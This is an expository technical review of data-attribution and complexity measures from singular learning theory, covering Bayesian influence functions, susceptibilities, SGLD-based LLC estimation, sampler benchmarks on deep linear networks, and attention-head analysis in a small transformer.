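Suppose a classifier's training set contains just three pictures, all labelled "airplane": plane A, plane B and a frog with the checkerboard patch. Let $\beta = 1$. Five invented draws give these losses:

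| Draw | Plane A | Plane B | Patched frog | (A − 0.3) × (B − 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.016 |

On draw 1, the loss on plane A is 0.1 below its average and the loss on plane B is 0.2 below its average, so the product of the two deviations is 0.02. The covariance is the average of this product over the five draws, which is 0.016. The same calculation for the frog and either plane gives exactly zero.

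If plane A counted 1.1 times, the average loss on plane B should therefore fall by 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.0016. Weighting the five draws by $\exp(-0.1\,\ell_A)$ and averaging again gives 0.2984, which matches the predicted fall. Ten extra copies of plane A are too large a change for the covariance approximation, which predicts an average of 0.14, while reweighting gives about 0.197.

Five draws would be far too few in practice, because two unrelated loss traces typically show a chance correlation of around 0.5 over five independent draws, compared with around 0.05 over 400.

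### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the Bayesian influence function (BIF) of a training example $z$ on an observable as

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z, \phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_z(w),\, \phi(w)\big)$$

with the covariance taken over the local posterior. The observable is usually the loss on another example. The BIF of plane A on plane B is then −0.016. A negative value means that more weight on one example lowers the expected loss on the other. A positive value means that it raises the loss, as one would expect for two identical pictures with different labels. The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues is the same covariance without the minus sign.

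Examples whose losses vary a lot can dominate the raw covariances, so Kreer and colleagues also divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two losses. The result is a correlation, which is 0.8 for the two planes. Correlations are easier to compare between pairs, but unlike covariances, they don't predict how far a loss will move.

A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the text's tokens, the words or word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the pairwise covariances, so the BIF between two texts of 1,000 tokens is the sum of a million token-to-token BIFs, and large positive and negative values may cancel. Computing the token-to-token BIFs takes no extra runs of the model, because one pass over a text gives the loss on every token.

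To estimate the BIF, Kreer and colleagues run several independent SGLD chains, compute the losses on all the training examples and queries at each draw, and take the sample covariances. With 10,000 inputs and 2,000 draws, the 20 million recorded losses are enough to estimate covariances for about 50 million pairs of inputs. In their language-model experiments, they vary only the attention weights, except in a few runs that also vary the MLP weights. Which weights vary affects the result, as do $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, because all three determine the distribution of the draws.

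### Susceptibilities

Adding weight to one example changes both the amount of data and its composition. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, change only the composition, by replacing a small share $h$ of the training distribution with other data, such as computer code. If $L'$ is the average loss on the new data, the total changes at the rate $L' - L$ as $h$ grows. The reweighting argument then gives the susceptibility of $\phi$ to this shift:

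$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\bar\phi}{dh} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\, L' - L)$$

When the new data consist of a single example $z$, this becomes the per-sample susceptibility, $\chi_z = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\, \ell_z - L)$. In a language model, $z is one token together with the text before it, so $\chi_z$ is a per-token susceptibility. For any other shift, the susceptibility is the average of the per-sample values over the new data, because $L'$ is an average of individual losses.

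The three pictures show what subtracting $L$ does. If the observable is the loss on plane B, its covariances with the losses on plane A, plane B and the frog are 0.016, 0.020 and 0, so its covariance with their average $L$ is 0.012. The per-sample susceptibilities are therefore −0.004, −0.008 and +0.012, which sum to zero. The BIF between the frog and plane B is zero, but the frog's susceptibility is positive because a larger share of frogs in the data leaves a smaller share for planes. A shift towards an equal mix of frogs and copies of plane A has a susceptibility of 0.004.

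The observable Baker and colleagues use to study a component of the network is the excess loss $K(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$, restricted to weight settings in which only that component's weights differ from their trained values. Its average under the restricted sampler, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the component's refined LLC estimate. The susceptibility therefore describes roughly how a shift in the data changes how tightly the data constrain the component's weights.

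The estimate needs two sampling runs, one that moves only the component's weights and one that moves all of them. Writing $\mathbb{E}_C$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the averages over these runs,

$$\hat\chi_z = -\mathbb{E}_C\big[K\,(\ell_z - L)\big] + \mathbb{E}_C[K]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_z - L]$$

The unrestricted run comes in because a data shift also changes how probable it is that the other weights stay at their trained values.

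This mixture complicates comparisons between components because every component's estimate includes the same list of values, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_z - L]$ for each input, multiplied by that component's average excess loss. If both averages came from the restricted run, the formula would be an ordinary covariance without these shared values. The shared values alone could make two heads with unrelated roles look similar, and they may have contributed to the nearly uniform pattern that Baker and colleagues found across attention heads. Later work also subtracts each input's average across components, which should remove much of a shared pattern.

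### The response matrix

A response matrix collects the susceptibilities, with a row for each component and a column for each input. It gives a first-order estimate of how each component responds to any small change in the data. The rows can also represent other observables. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues use a model's losses on 3 or 15 groups of benchmark questions as rows and 74,508 training examples as columns.

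Baker and colleagues interpret a negative entry as expression, meaning that the attention head supports the prediction of that token. For example, if a head helps to predict closing brackets, draws that damage it raise both the overall loss and the loss on a closing bracket, so the covariance is positive and the entry is negative. They interpret a positive entry as suppression, meaning that the head makes the token less probable, so damaging the head would make the token more probable.

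Interpreting positive entries as suppression is too strong. The entries measure departures from the component's average covariance over all inputs, which is normally above zero. An input unrelated to the component therefore gets a positive entry, as the frog did (+0.012 with a covariance of zero). To show suppression, one would have to check that the covariance between $K$ and $\ell_z$ is negative before subtracting $L$.

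Baker and colleagues warn against comparing the magnitudes of responses to different data shifts, since a distribution further from the training data is a larger shift. The estimator also omits a scale factor that differs between components. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) shows that dividing each row by its standard deviation removes this factor. But the division also gives a component that hardly responds the same overall scale as one that responds strongly, which can magnify noise.

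Elliott and Murfet demonstrate the idea on a system whose structure is known in advance, the Ising model, which is a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They divided a 20-by-20 grid into three regions, with a wall between B and C and open borders between A and the other two. From 20,000 simulated configurations, they computed the covariance between single magnets and the total magnetisation of each region. A reader could reconstruct the layout from these covariances alone. Every magnet varied most with its own region, with covariances of about 25 to 41. Magnets in B had covariances between 0 and 1 with C, as did magnets in C with B. Both groups had covariances of about 11 to 16 with A.

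The accuracy of a similar test depended on temperature. In another grid, a wall with a one-magnet gap separated two halves, which also touched around the grid's outer edge. At intermediate temperatures, a magnet's covariance with its own half was more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. Near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align, the ratio fell towards 1, although the wall was unchanged. A badly chosen $n\beta$ could similarly hide a real division inside a neural network.

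### Classical influence functions

Statisticians have estimated the influence of single examples since the 1970s. The classical influence function describes how the minimum of the loss moves when an example gains weight. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, the minimum moves by $-(nH)^{-1} g_z$. Multiplying by the observable's gradient $g_\phi$ gives the change in the observable:

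$$\mathrm{IF}(z, \phi) = -\,g_\phi^{\top}\,(nH)^{-1}\, g_z$$

Inverting the Hessian means dividing by the curvature in each direction. In a singular model some curvatures are zero, so the inverse does not exist. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every curvature. Even with damping, large networks need approximations, because the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. EK-FAC, a leading approximation, treats each layer separately and simplifies its matrix. Kreer and colleagues note that no amount of data removes the resulting error, and that EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers.

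The BIF needs no inverse, but for a quadratic loss it gives almost the same answer. The local posterior is then a Gaussian centred at $w^*$ with covariance matrix $(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If the loss on $z$ and the observable are approximately linear near $w^*$, their covariance depends only on this matrix and the two gradients:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z, \phi) \approx -\,g_\phi^{\top}\,(n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, g_z$$

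At $\beta = 1$ this is exactly the damped classical formula, with the localization strength as the damping constant.

In the formula, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes in proportion to $1/(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$, so flat directions contribute most. That should help detect a backdoor that lies in directions clean pictures don't constrain. But the difference between directions can be small. At the Pythia-6.9B settings of $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, the divisor is 300 for a direction with zero curvature and 330 for one with curvature 3. If most curvatures are this small, the BIF is close to the plain product of the two gradients divided by 300. Kreer and colleagues use that product as a baseline, and it requires one gradient per example instead of a sampling run.

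The sampled covariance picks up higher-order effects that both gradient formulas miss. Suppose two inputs share a trigger and the network fits both so well that their gradients are zero. Their classical influence on each other is then zero at any damping. But if each loss has a curvature of 100 in a direction that affects the loss on almost no other example, the BIF at these settings is about −0.055 and the two loss traces are perfectly correlated. This effect could account for most of the signal from a backdoor that the network has learned almost perfectly.

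The excess loss always has zero gradient at a minimum, so susceptibilities that use it as the observable consist entirely of higher-order effects. Elliott and Murfet's formula for these susceptibilities includes a term that compares the curvature of each example's loss with the average curvature. This term varies between examples even when the loss is exactly quadratic, so structure in the susceptibilities is not the direct evidence of a non-quadratic loss that Elliott and Murfet take it to be.

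### From the training set to the data source

The theory defines susceptibilities using the average loss over everything the data source could produce, but a researcher has only a training set and must estimate them from that. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that the training-set estimator is consistent as $n\beta$ goes to infinity while $\beta$ goes to zero, meaning that the probability of an error above any fixed size goes to zero. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the average error also goes to zero.

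As $n\beta$ grows, the posterior concentrates near the lowest losses, where the geometry of the minimum determines the averages. As $\beta$ shrinks, the effect of chance variation in the training sample shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\beta$. Watanabe's temperature, $\beta = 1/\log n$, satisfies both conditions as $n$ grows, but $\beta$ falls slowly. With a million examples, $\sqrt\beta$ is still 0.27. Baker and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ with a million training texts. Their $\beta$ is tiny, but $n\beta$ is fixed at a modest value, so the theorem provides little support for their estimates.

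The theorem is also weaker than it may sound. In the quadratic example, the true and estimated covariances both shrink to zero as $n\beta$ grows, so their difference would vanish even if one were always twice the other. The proof is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the leading terms of the averages that make up the covariance agree. However, the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are analytic functions of the weights, a strong form of smoothness that excludes networks with ReLUs.

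Finally, the theorem concerns exact averages over the posterior. Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave out the errors SGLD adds through its finite step size, finite run length and the correlation between successive draws. They cite earlier work showing that with a constant step size, some bias remains no matter how long the sampler runs.

For per-token susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues used four chains of 100 draws, with $\gamma = 300$ and a step size of 0.001. If they recorded every step, the quadratic example gives a correlation of 0.85 between successive positions in a free direction. The 400 draws are then worth about 64 independent ones for estimating a covariance, and two unrelated loss traces would typically show a chance correlation of about 0.12. In the same example, the step size makes the sampled variance about 8% too large in a free direction and 82% too large in a direction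 with curvature 50, before counting the noise from small batches. Longer runs would reduce the chance correlations, but only smaller steps would correct the variances.

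## Tests with known answers and the effect of sampler settings

There is no general bound on the errors SGLD adds, so the best check is to run it on networks whose LLC is known exactly. Very few kinds of network have a known LLC. The most useful is the deep linear network, which multiplies the input by a series of matrices with no ReLUs in between.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different chains of matrices have the same product, so the weights can change in many ways without changing the output. Suppose a network has two 2-by-2 matrices, eight weights in all, and the correct output is always zero. One perfect solution has an invertible first matrix and zeros in the second. Any change to the second matrix then alters the output, so the data fix its four entries and the LLC is 4/2 = 2. Another perfect solution has zeros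 in both matrices. The LLC there is 3/2, although every curvature is zero and so a count of non-zero curvatures would give 0.

In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC among the perfect solutions of any deep linear network. For ten 1,000-by-1,000 matrices whose product has rank 500, the formula gives 443,750. If the data fixed all 10 million weights, the LLC would be 5 million.

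Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula in 545 random networks, which ranged from about a thousand to about 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 layers. They passed random inputs through each network and used its own outputs as the correct answers, so its weights were a perfect solution. They then ran SGLD at Watanabe's temperature with $\gamma = 1$ and batches of 500. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely at every size, and also did so when the sampler started from weights found by ordinary training.

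They also compared the sampler with a slower, more exact one on a small ReLU network, for which no formula exists. The slower sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects some steps to cancel the error due to step size. The two samplers' results agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so small batches and uncorrected steps added little error in this test.

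These results are good evidence that the estimator can work in very large models, but the linear test was an easier case than a language model. Each network fitted its data perfectly, which no language model does, so the gradient on every example was zero at $w^*$ and batches added no noise there.

The sampler settings were also very different. With a million examples at Watanabe's temperature ($n\beta \approx 72{,}000$), a direction in the quadratic example needs a curvature of only 0.000014 to contribute half its true value to the estimate. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$ for the Pythia language models, which raises that curvature to 10. The linear networks therefore show that the method works when the data dominate the pull, which they may not do in the language models.

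### Comparing samplers

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC of any perfect solution, but the solution being tested may have a larger one, as the values of 2 and 3/2 above illustrate. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used newer mathematics to compute the exact LLC at the solution they tested. They distinguished "special" solutions, which have the smallest LLC, from "generic" ones, which are chosen more freely. Because the exact calculation is impractical for generic solutions in large networks, they tested generic solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, and special ones in networks with up to 100 million. They also added noise to the correct answers to make the test more realistic.

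They compared five samplers on 100 problems per size class, with 50,000 steps each:

- Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight.
- RMSPropSGLD divides each weight's step size by the typical size of its recent gradients, so that weights in steep directions take smaller steps.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- SGHMC and SGNHT give the weights momentum.

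Every sampler had a mean error of about zero at some step size. Steps that are too small give low estimates and steps that are too large give high ones, so even a poor sampler will usually be right on average at some step size in between. Better measures of a sampler are the width of the range of good step sizes, the scatter of the estimates and the number of failed runs.

By these standards, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did best on special solutions with a million weights or more. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 weights, and smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

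Hitchcock and Hoogland favour RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above the largest possible LLC, which is half the number of weights. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, with no clear sign of failure in its output.

The ranking changed in the small networks, where SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds of solution. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but estimates that were too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were consistently too high at generic solutions, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain, and at most slightly too high at special ones. Both errors exaggerate the difference in LLC between the two kinds of solution. If a network moves towards a more singular solution during training, part of the measured fall in its LLC could therefore be an artefact of the sampler.

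Researchers often only need to know which of two LLCs is larger. The adaptive samplers put pairs of larger networks in the right order over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. But these networks differed greatly in width and depth, so many of the pairs were probably easy to order. Comparing two stages in the training of one network would be a harder test.

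Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a four-layer language model made only of attention heads. For the head they show, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at several step sizes, and plain SGLD did not. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a head, so the similarity across step sizes doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

Deep linear networks also lack one important kind of singularity. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby perfect solutions, whereas a loss of $w^4$ has one constraint and an LLC of 1/4 instead of 1/2. So the tests leave out the case in which the LLC differs most from a simple count of constraints.

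Theory also doesn't explain why the samplers succeed. The usual convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with the distance from some point. But the loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, or degree 80 for 40 layers. Far enough from $w^*$, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of sampling near $w^*$ an open problem.

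### Step size

Lau and colleagues found that step size matters more than any other setting. In the quadratic example, each step of plain SGLD multiplies the distance from $w^*$ by $1 - \frac{\eta}{2}(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$ before adding noise. If $\eta(n\beta\mu + \gamma)$ exceeds 4, the distance grows at every step and the run diverges. With $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 300$ and $\eta = 0.001$, this happens in any direction with a curvature above about 123. Just below the limit, the run does not diverge, but the draws spread too widely and the LLC estimate is too high. If the steps are very small, the draws do not spread far enough before the run ends, and the estimate is too low.

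A calculation from MALA can reveal a bad step size. At some steps, say one in twenty, the researcher computes the probability that MALA would have accepted the step. Lau and colleagues recommend an average of 0.90 to 0.95. If the average is lower, the step size should be reduced, because a low value indicates large numerical errors. Lau and colleagues explain low values the same way but advise increasing the step size, which must be a slip.

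### Run length, burn-in and the pull back

The pull towards $w^*$ takes about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to act. Before then, the draws in a free direction spread like a random walk, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\eta T}$ after $T$ steps. Afterwards it levels off at $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. Here are three combinations of settings for plain SGLD, the last of which Lau and colleagues used for their largest linear networks:

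| $\gamma$ | Step size $\eta$ | Run length | Steps for the pull to act | Final spread | Spread reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 4,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4,000 | 4 million | 10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.00000002 | 50,000 | 100 million | 1 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the pull acts early and holds every weight to within about 0.01 of its trained value, so the data have little influence unless $n\beta\mu$ is comparable to 10,000. At $n\beta = 30$, that requires a curvature $\mu$ of about 333. At much lower curvature, the draws are close to plain random noise around $w^*$.

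In the second row, the pull has almost no effect during the run, so only the loss and the run length limit the draws. In a direction with $n\beta\mu = 1{,}000$, the loss confines them to about 0.03 within roughly 40 steps. In a free direction they keep spreading, and doubling the run length would double their variance, so the run length is effectively another localization setting.

The same is true of the third row, so $\gamma$ had almost no effect in the successful tests on the largest linear networks. The run length mattered more. In the quadratic example, a run of that length would bring a direction with curvature 0.05 to 97% of its true contribution, but a direction with curvature 0.001 to only 7%. A fully settled sampler would bring the lower-curvature direction to 99%.

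Draws taken before the sampler has settled are a bigger problem for comparing inputs. If the losses on two inputs both rise as the weights drift, they will have a positive covariance even if they depend on entirely different weights. Comparing the first and second halves of a run, or several independent runs, would help reveal this.

The usual check on burn-in is whether a plot of the training loss is flat. Lau and colleagues recommend running the sampler until it is, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. But movement in a free direction does not change the training loss, and movement in a direction that only rare inputs use hardly changes it, so the plot can be flat while the losses on those inputs are still drifting.

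These figures depend on how a paper defines its settings. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* writes the pull as $\gamma$ times the squared distance, without the factor of ½, although its update rule matches the version with the ½. Code that followed the formula without the ½ would halve the time the pull takes to act and shrink the final spread by a factor of about 1.4.

Preconditioning changes the times much more. On Pythia-6.9B, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used a step size of 0.000003 and runs of 100 steps. With plain SGLD, the pull would take about 2,200 steps to act, but the paper's sampler divides the step size by each weight's typical gradient. If that gradient is 0.01, the pull acts in about 22 steps. The published settings alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the draws settled.

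### Batch size, inverse temperature and localization

Small batches make the gradient noisy, which adds to the noise that SGLD injects deliberately. If the gradient for one weight has variance $s^2$ across examples, a batch of $m$ examples increases the noise variance by a fraction of about $\eta(n\beta)^2 s^2/4m$. At the settings for the largest linear networks and with $s = 1$, the increase is 5% for batches of 500 and 82% for batches of 32. At $n\beta = 30$, with the same step size, it is negligible.

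The estimator also needs the loss at $w^*$, and multiplies any error in it by $n\beta$. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured this loss on a single batch of 500 examples. If losses had a standard deviation of 0.1 from example to example, the LLC estimate would be off by about 320. That error is minor when the true value is 443,750 but could be serious in a small network. Using more examples for this one measurement would reduce the error and take little extra compute.

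A large $n\beta$ therefore makes the sampler more sensitive to batch noise. The estimates on Pythia also depend on $n\beta$, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* reports that Watanabe's setting did not give stable results. So the paper compares training stages within one model at fixed settings, and assumes that the temperature affects every stage similarly.

Too large a $\gamma$ hides the influence of the data, as in the first row of the table. If $\gamma$ is too small, the draws may move into a region where the loss is lower than at $w^*$, which can make the LLC estimate negative even if $w^*$ is a local minimum. Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step size, a shorter run or a larger $\gamma$, but the first two risk exploring too little. For difficult cases they recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the run. The Pythia experiments used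 a $\gamma$ at least 30 times as large, with very short runs.

Discarding bad runs can also bias the results. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, under different training settings, and removed negative and divergent estimates by hand. They say these were too rare to change the curves. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. One would expect this if these settings favour simpler solutions, but nobody knows the true LLC values.

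### Networks with a known mechanism

Another kind of test checks whether the LLC estimate changes along with known changes inside a network. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* trained deep linear networks to reproduce a matrix with five independent patterns. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the patterns in stages, so the rank of its overall matrix rises step by step. The estimated LLC rose at the same points where the training loss fell.

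During this training the weights were not at a minimum of the training loss, so the paper replaced the correct answers with the network's own current outputs. The current weights always minimize this new loss, which avoids the large negative estimates that a slope in the loss can produce. In this test the estimate responded to a real internal change, though the same change was already visible in the training loss.

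Researchers have worked out how small networks do modular addition. The networks represent numbers as angles and combine the angles. Such a network may first memorise the training examples and only later learn this general method. The LLC may fall at that point, because a general rule should need fewer constraints than a table of memorised answers. Nobody has an exact LLC for these networks, so a fall would support this interpretation but wouldn't confirm the estimated values. Modular addition is one of the two cases in which Vaintrob thinks singular learning theory fails.

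One researcher reported a less favourable result in a 2026 forum post on a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The researcher trained a small ReLU network to pass sparse features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. During training, the effective number of dimensions in use was expected to jump suddenly from about 1.81 to 2. Of 20 networks trained from different random starting points, only about 25% showed a clean jump. In those, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same training run.

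The researcher then changed how sparse the features were. At one sparsity level the network kept exactly two features and went through no transition, yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard case. The individual features also emerged early, around step 700, while the LLC rose with the later jump.

This is a single author's informal report on a very small network. With five clean cases in 20, the true share of clean cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and probably the curvature of the loss, which could increase the drift at fixed sampler settings. Earlier work cited by Lau and colleagues found that, in a toy model of superposition, the loss and the LLC moved in opposite directions in a series of steps. Still, one sound counterexample is enough to show that a change in the LLC does not by itself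 reveal a new mechanism. The post's advice to use many training runs and a second measurement is sensible even if its exact figures are wrong.

### Compressibility in Pythia

For large language models, the closest thing to an independent check is compression. If many directions in weight space are free, one should be able to store the weights less precisely without much harm. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves a version of this idea. There is a way to encode data using a model whose extra cost, compared with knowing the true distribution, grows as $\lambda \log n$. A less formal argument then links this to rounding. For a loss tolerance $\epsilon$ and $d$ weights, the number of bits needed per weight should be about

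$$b \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The paper tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, after 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. It rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Models with higher LLC estimates needed more values. Straight-line fits had an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

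However, the fits left out some stages of training, and both quantities rise during training. The paper's plots against training step look much like its plots against the LLC. Many quantities that grow steadily during training would correlate well with compressibility, so the high $R^2$ is only modest evidence that the LLC estimate measures what it is meant to measure. Comparing models at the same stage of training but with different LLCs would be a stronger test.

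The size of the estimates is also a problem, because they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, whereas rounding each weight to one of just two values takes one bit. The formula omits constants, and rounding each weight separately is an inefficient way to exploit free directions, but the gap is enormous. The experiment can therefore support the ordering of the estimates but not their values, which the paper calls unrealistic.

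Other kinds of compression gave mixed results. Replacing matrices with products of thinner ones mostly gave the expected pattern, but the curve for Pythia-6.9B flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size also gave roughly the expected pattern. Adding noise of the same size to every weight gave a more complicated pattern, which the authors attribute to weights changing in size during training. Removing random attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

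The estimates also imply that the draws did not behave very much like the original model. The LLC estimate is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss, so at $n\beta = 30$ an estimate of 100 means a rise of about 3.3. If this is the loss per token, as the paper defines it, the correct token becomes about 28 times less probable on a typical prediction. The rise is more than six times the 0.5 allowed in the compression test, and it fits Ji and colleagues' finding that standard localization changed the predictions of Pythia-1B.

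## Observations inside small language models

Nobody knows the exact LLC of a language model, but researchers can check whether sampling identifies the same parts of the model, or stages of its training, as other methods do. Much of this work used one small transformer. It has 3 million weights, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs. Researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a collection of web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, code and emails. Its heads are labeled by layer and position, so 0:1 is a head in the first layer and 1:6 is one in the second.

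### Stages of training

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole network at many points in training. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate switched between rising and falling. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) summarises what changed in each stage. In the first 900 steps, the model learned common pairs of tokens. In the second stage, it learned longer phrases, including some with gaps. The heads needed for induction began to form in the third and fourth stages, which ended at about step 17,500.

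Induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If a patent mentions "Prior Art" and the word "Prior" comes up again, induction makes "Art" more probable. An induction circuit does this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head stores, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Prior" and copy it.

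Two other measurements support the stage boundaries. One measures how strongly a head attends to the correct earlier position, and the other measures how much the model benefits from a longer context. Both changed mostly during the fourth stage. A third, which measures how much the induction heads rely on the previous-token heads, matches the boundaries less closely. It rose gradually from about step 2,000, then faster from near step 8,500, where the fourth stage begins. So the turning point in the LLC marks an acceleration in the circuit's development, which had started much earlier.

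A turning point in the LLC curve separates the fifth stage from the fourth, but Hoogland and colleagues did not determine what mainly changed in the model during the fifth stage.

### Telling heads apart

The paper that introduced refined LLCs measured them for each head of the same model. The curves over training separated the heads by type and led to the discovery of a multigram circuit, which predicts common phrases. To find out what individual heads did, the paper used ablation, which means switching a head off and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Ablating any of the heads 1:0 to 1:5 mainly hurt the prediction of common phrases, with or without gaps, so the paper calls these six the multigram heads. The other two heads in the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7, are induction heads. In the first layer, 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads and 0:5 attends to the current token.

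Later studies could use these roles as an answer key, because they came from ablations and attention patterns.

Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities against it. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and estimated each token's susceptibility for every head. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer's response matrix. PCA finds the mixture of heads along which the tokens differ most, then the mixture that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.

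The first component was almost uniform across heads and accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It separated the ends of words, closing brackets and repeated sequences from spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's ability to divide text into words. Because every head shares this pattern, it doesn't help to tell the heads apart. Part of it may also come from the values that the estimator adds to every component.

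The second component separated the two induction heads in the second layer from the six multigram heads. The tokens at its two extremes were mostly repeated sequences and word endings. Baker and colleagues trained three more models from different random starting points, and the second component separated the induction heads in all of them, although those heads were in different positions. This makes noise an unlikely explanation, even though the component accounted for only 0.39% of the variance in the original model's second layer. Two of the four models have two induction heads in the second layer and two have one. Given those numbers, random guessing would identify the right heads in all four models about once in 50,000 attempts.

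The match in the first layer is less clean. There the component singled out the two previous-token heads and 0:5, the current-token head, which isn't in the standard description of an induction circuit. Wang and colleagues define the circuit to include it, which makes the match exact. The head may well take part in induction, but the match is weaker evidence because it depends on this broader definition.

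Baker and colleagues also repeated the PCA with ten different samples of tokens, and the components barely changed, so the choice of tokens does not explain them. The components could still reflect an accidental pattern in the few hundred sampled weight settings, which would affect every sample of tokens in the same way. The agreement between four separately trained models is better evidence against that.

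The third component was related to closing brackets. Ablation had already linked three of the five heads on one side of it to matching brackets. Baker and colleagues say this correspondence is less clear than the one for induction, and the component accounts for only 0.11% of the variance in the second layer. They also compared six types of token at both ends of three components in each of two layers, which gives 72 percentages. Some token type will stand out in a set that large even if the components mean little. The second component's grouping of heads is stronger evidence because earlier work had already established the correct grouping.

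### What a susceptibility says about a head

Baker and colleagues studied two heads on computer code and mathematics problems and found almost no correlation between a head's susceptibilities and the effect of ablating it. One might expect a correlation, because if a susceptibility shows that a head supports the prediction of a token, ablating that head should make the token harder to predict. Baker and colleagues take the lack of correlation as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information. In one passage of legal text, for example, the repeated phrases stood out in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the ablation results or the original losses.

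The lack of correlation also weakens their interpretation of the signs as expression and suppression. Another of their tests, which compared average susceptibilities with each head's direct effect on the probability of a token, weakens it too. The relationship was very weak, and its direction varied from head to head. Ablation also has problems, since later layers can compensate for a missing head. Still, a susceptibility seems to be informative mainly when compared with those of other heads or tokens.

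On repeated sequences in patent text, the susceptibilities of the multigram heads shifted upwards, which Baker and colleagues interpreted as suppression. But the susceptibilities of induction head 1:6 also shifted upwards, though by less, so the same interpretation would imply that an induction head opposes induction. The second component distinguishes the two kinds of head because their susceptibilities shift by different amounts.

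The susceptibility to a dataset should equal the average susceptibility to its tokens, apart from a known factor of 10. Separate estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.958, and the fitted factor was 9.8. The token susceptibilities can therefore be used to explain why a head responds unusually to one kind of text. For example, head 0:1 had a strongly negative susceptibility to code. Its total negative susceptibility differed from that of head 0:0 by 60,000 points, and about 17,000 of those points came from the space character, which is very common in code.

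The values also depend on how a token is used. For head 0:0, the token "to" had a positive susceptibility in ordinary sentences and a negative one when it was part of "\to", a command that draws an arrow in mathematical typesetting. For head 1:7, slashes had positive values in web addresses and negative ones in expressions like "saving/committing".

### Susceptibilities during training

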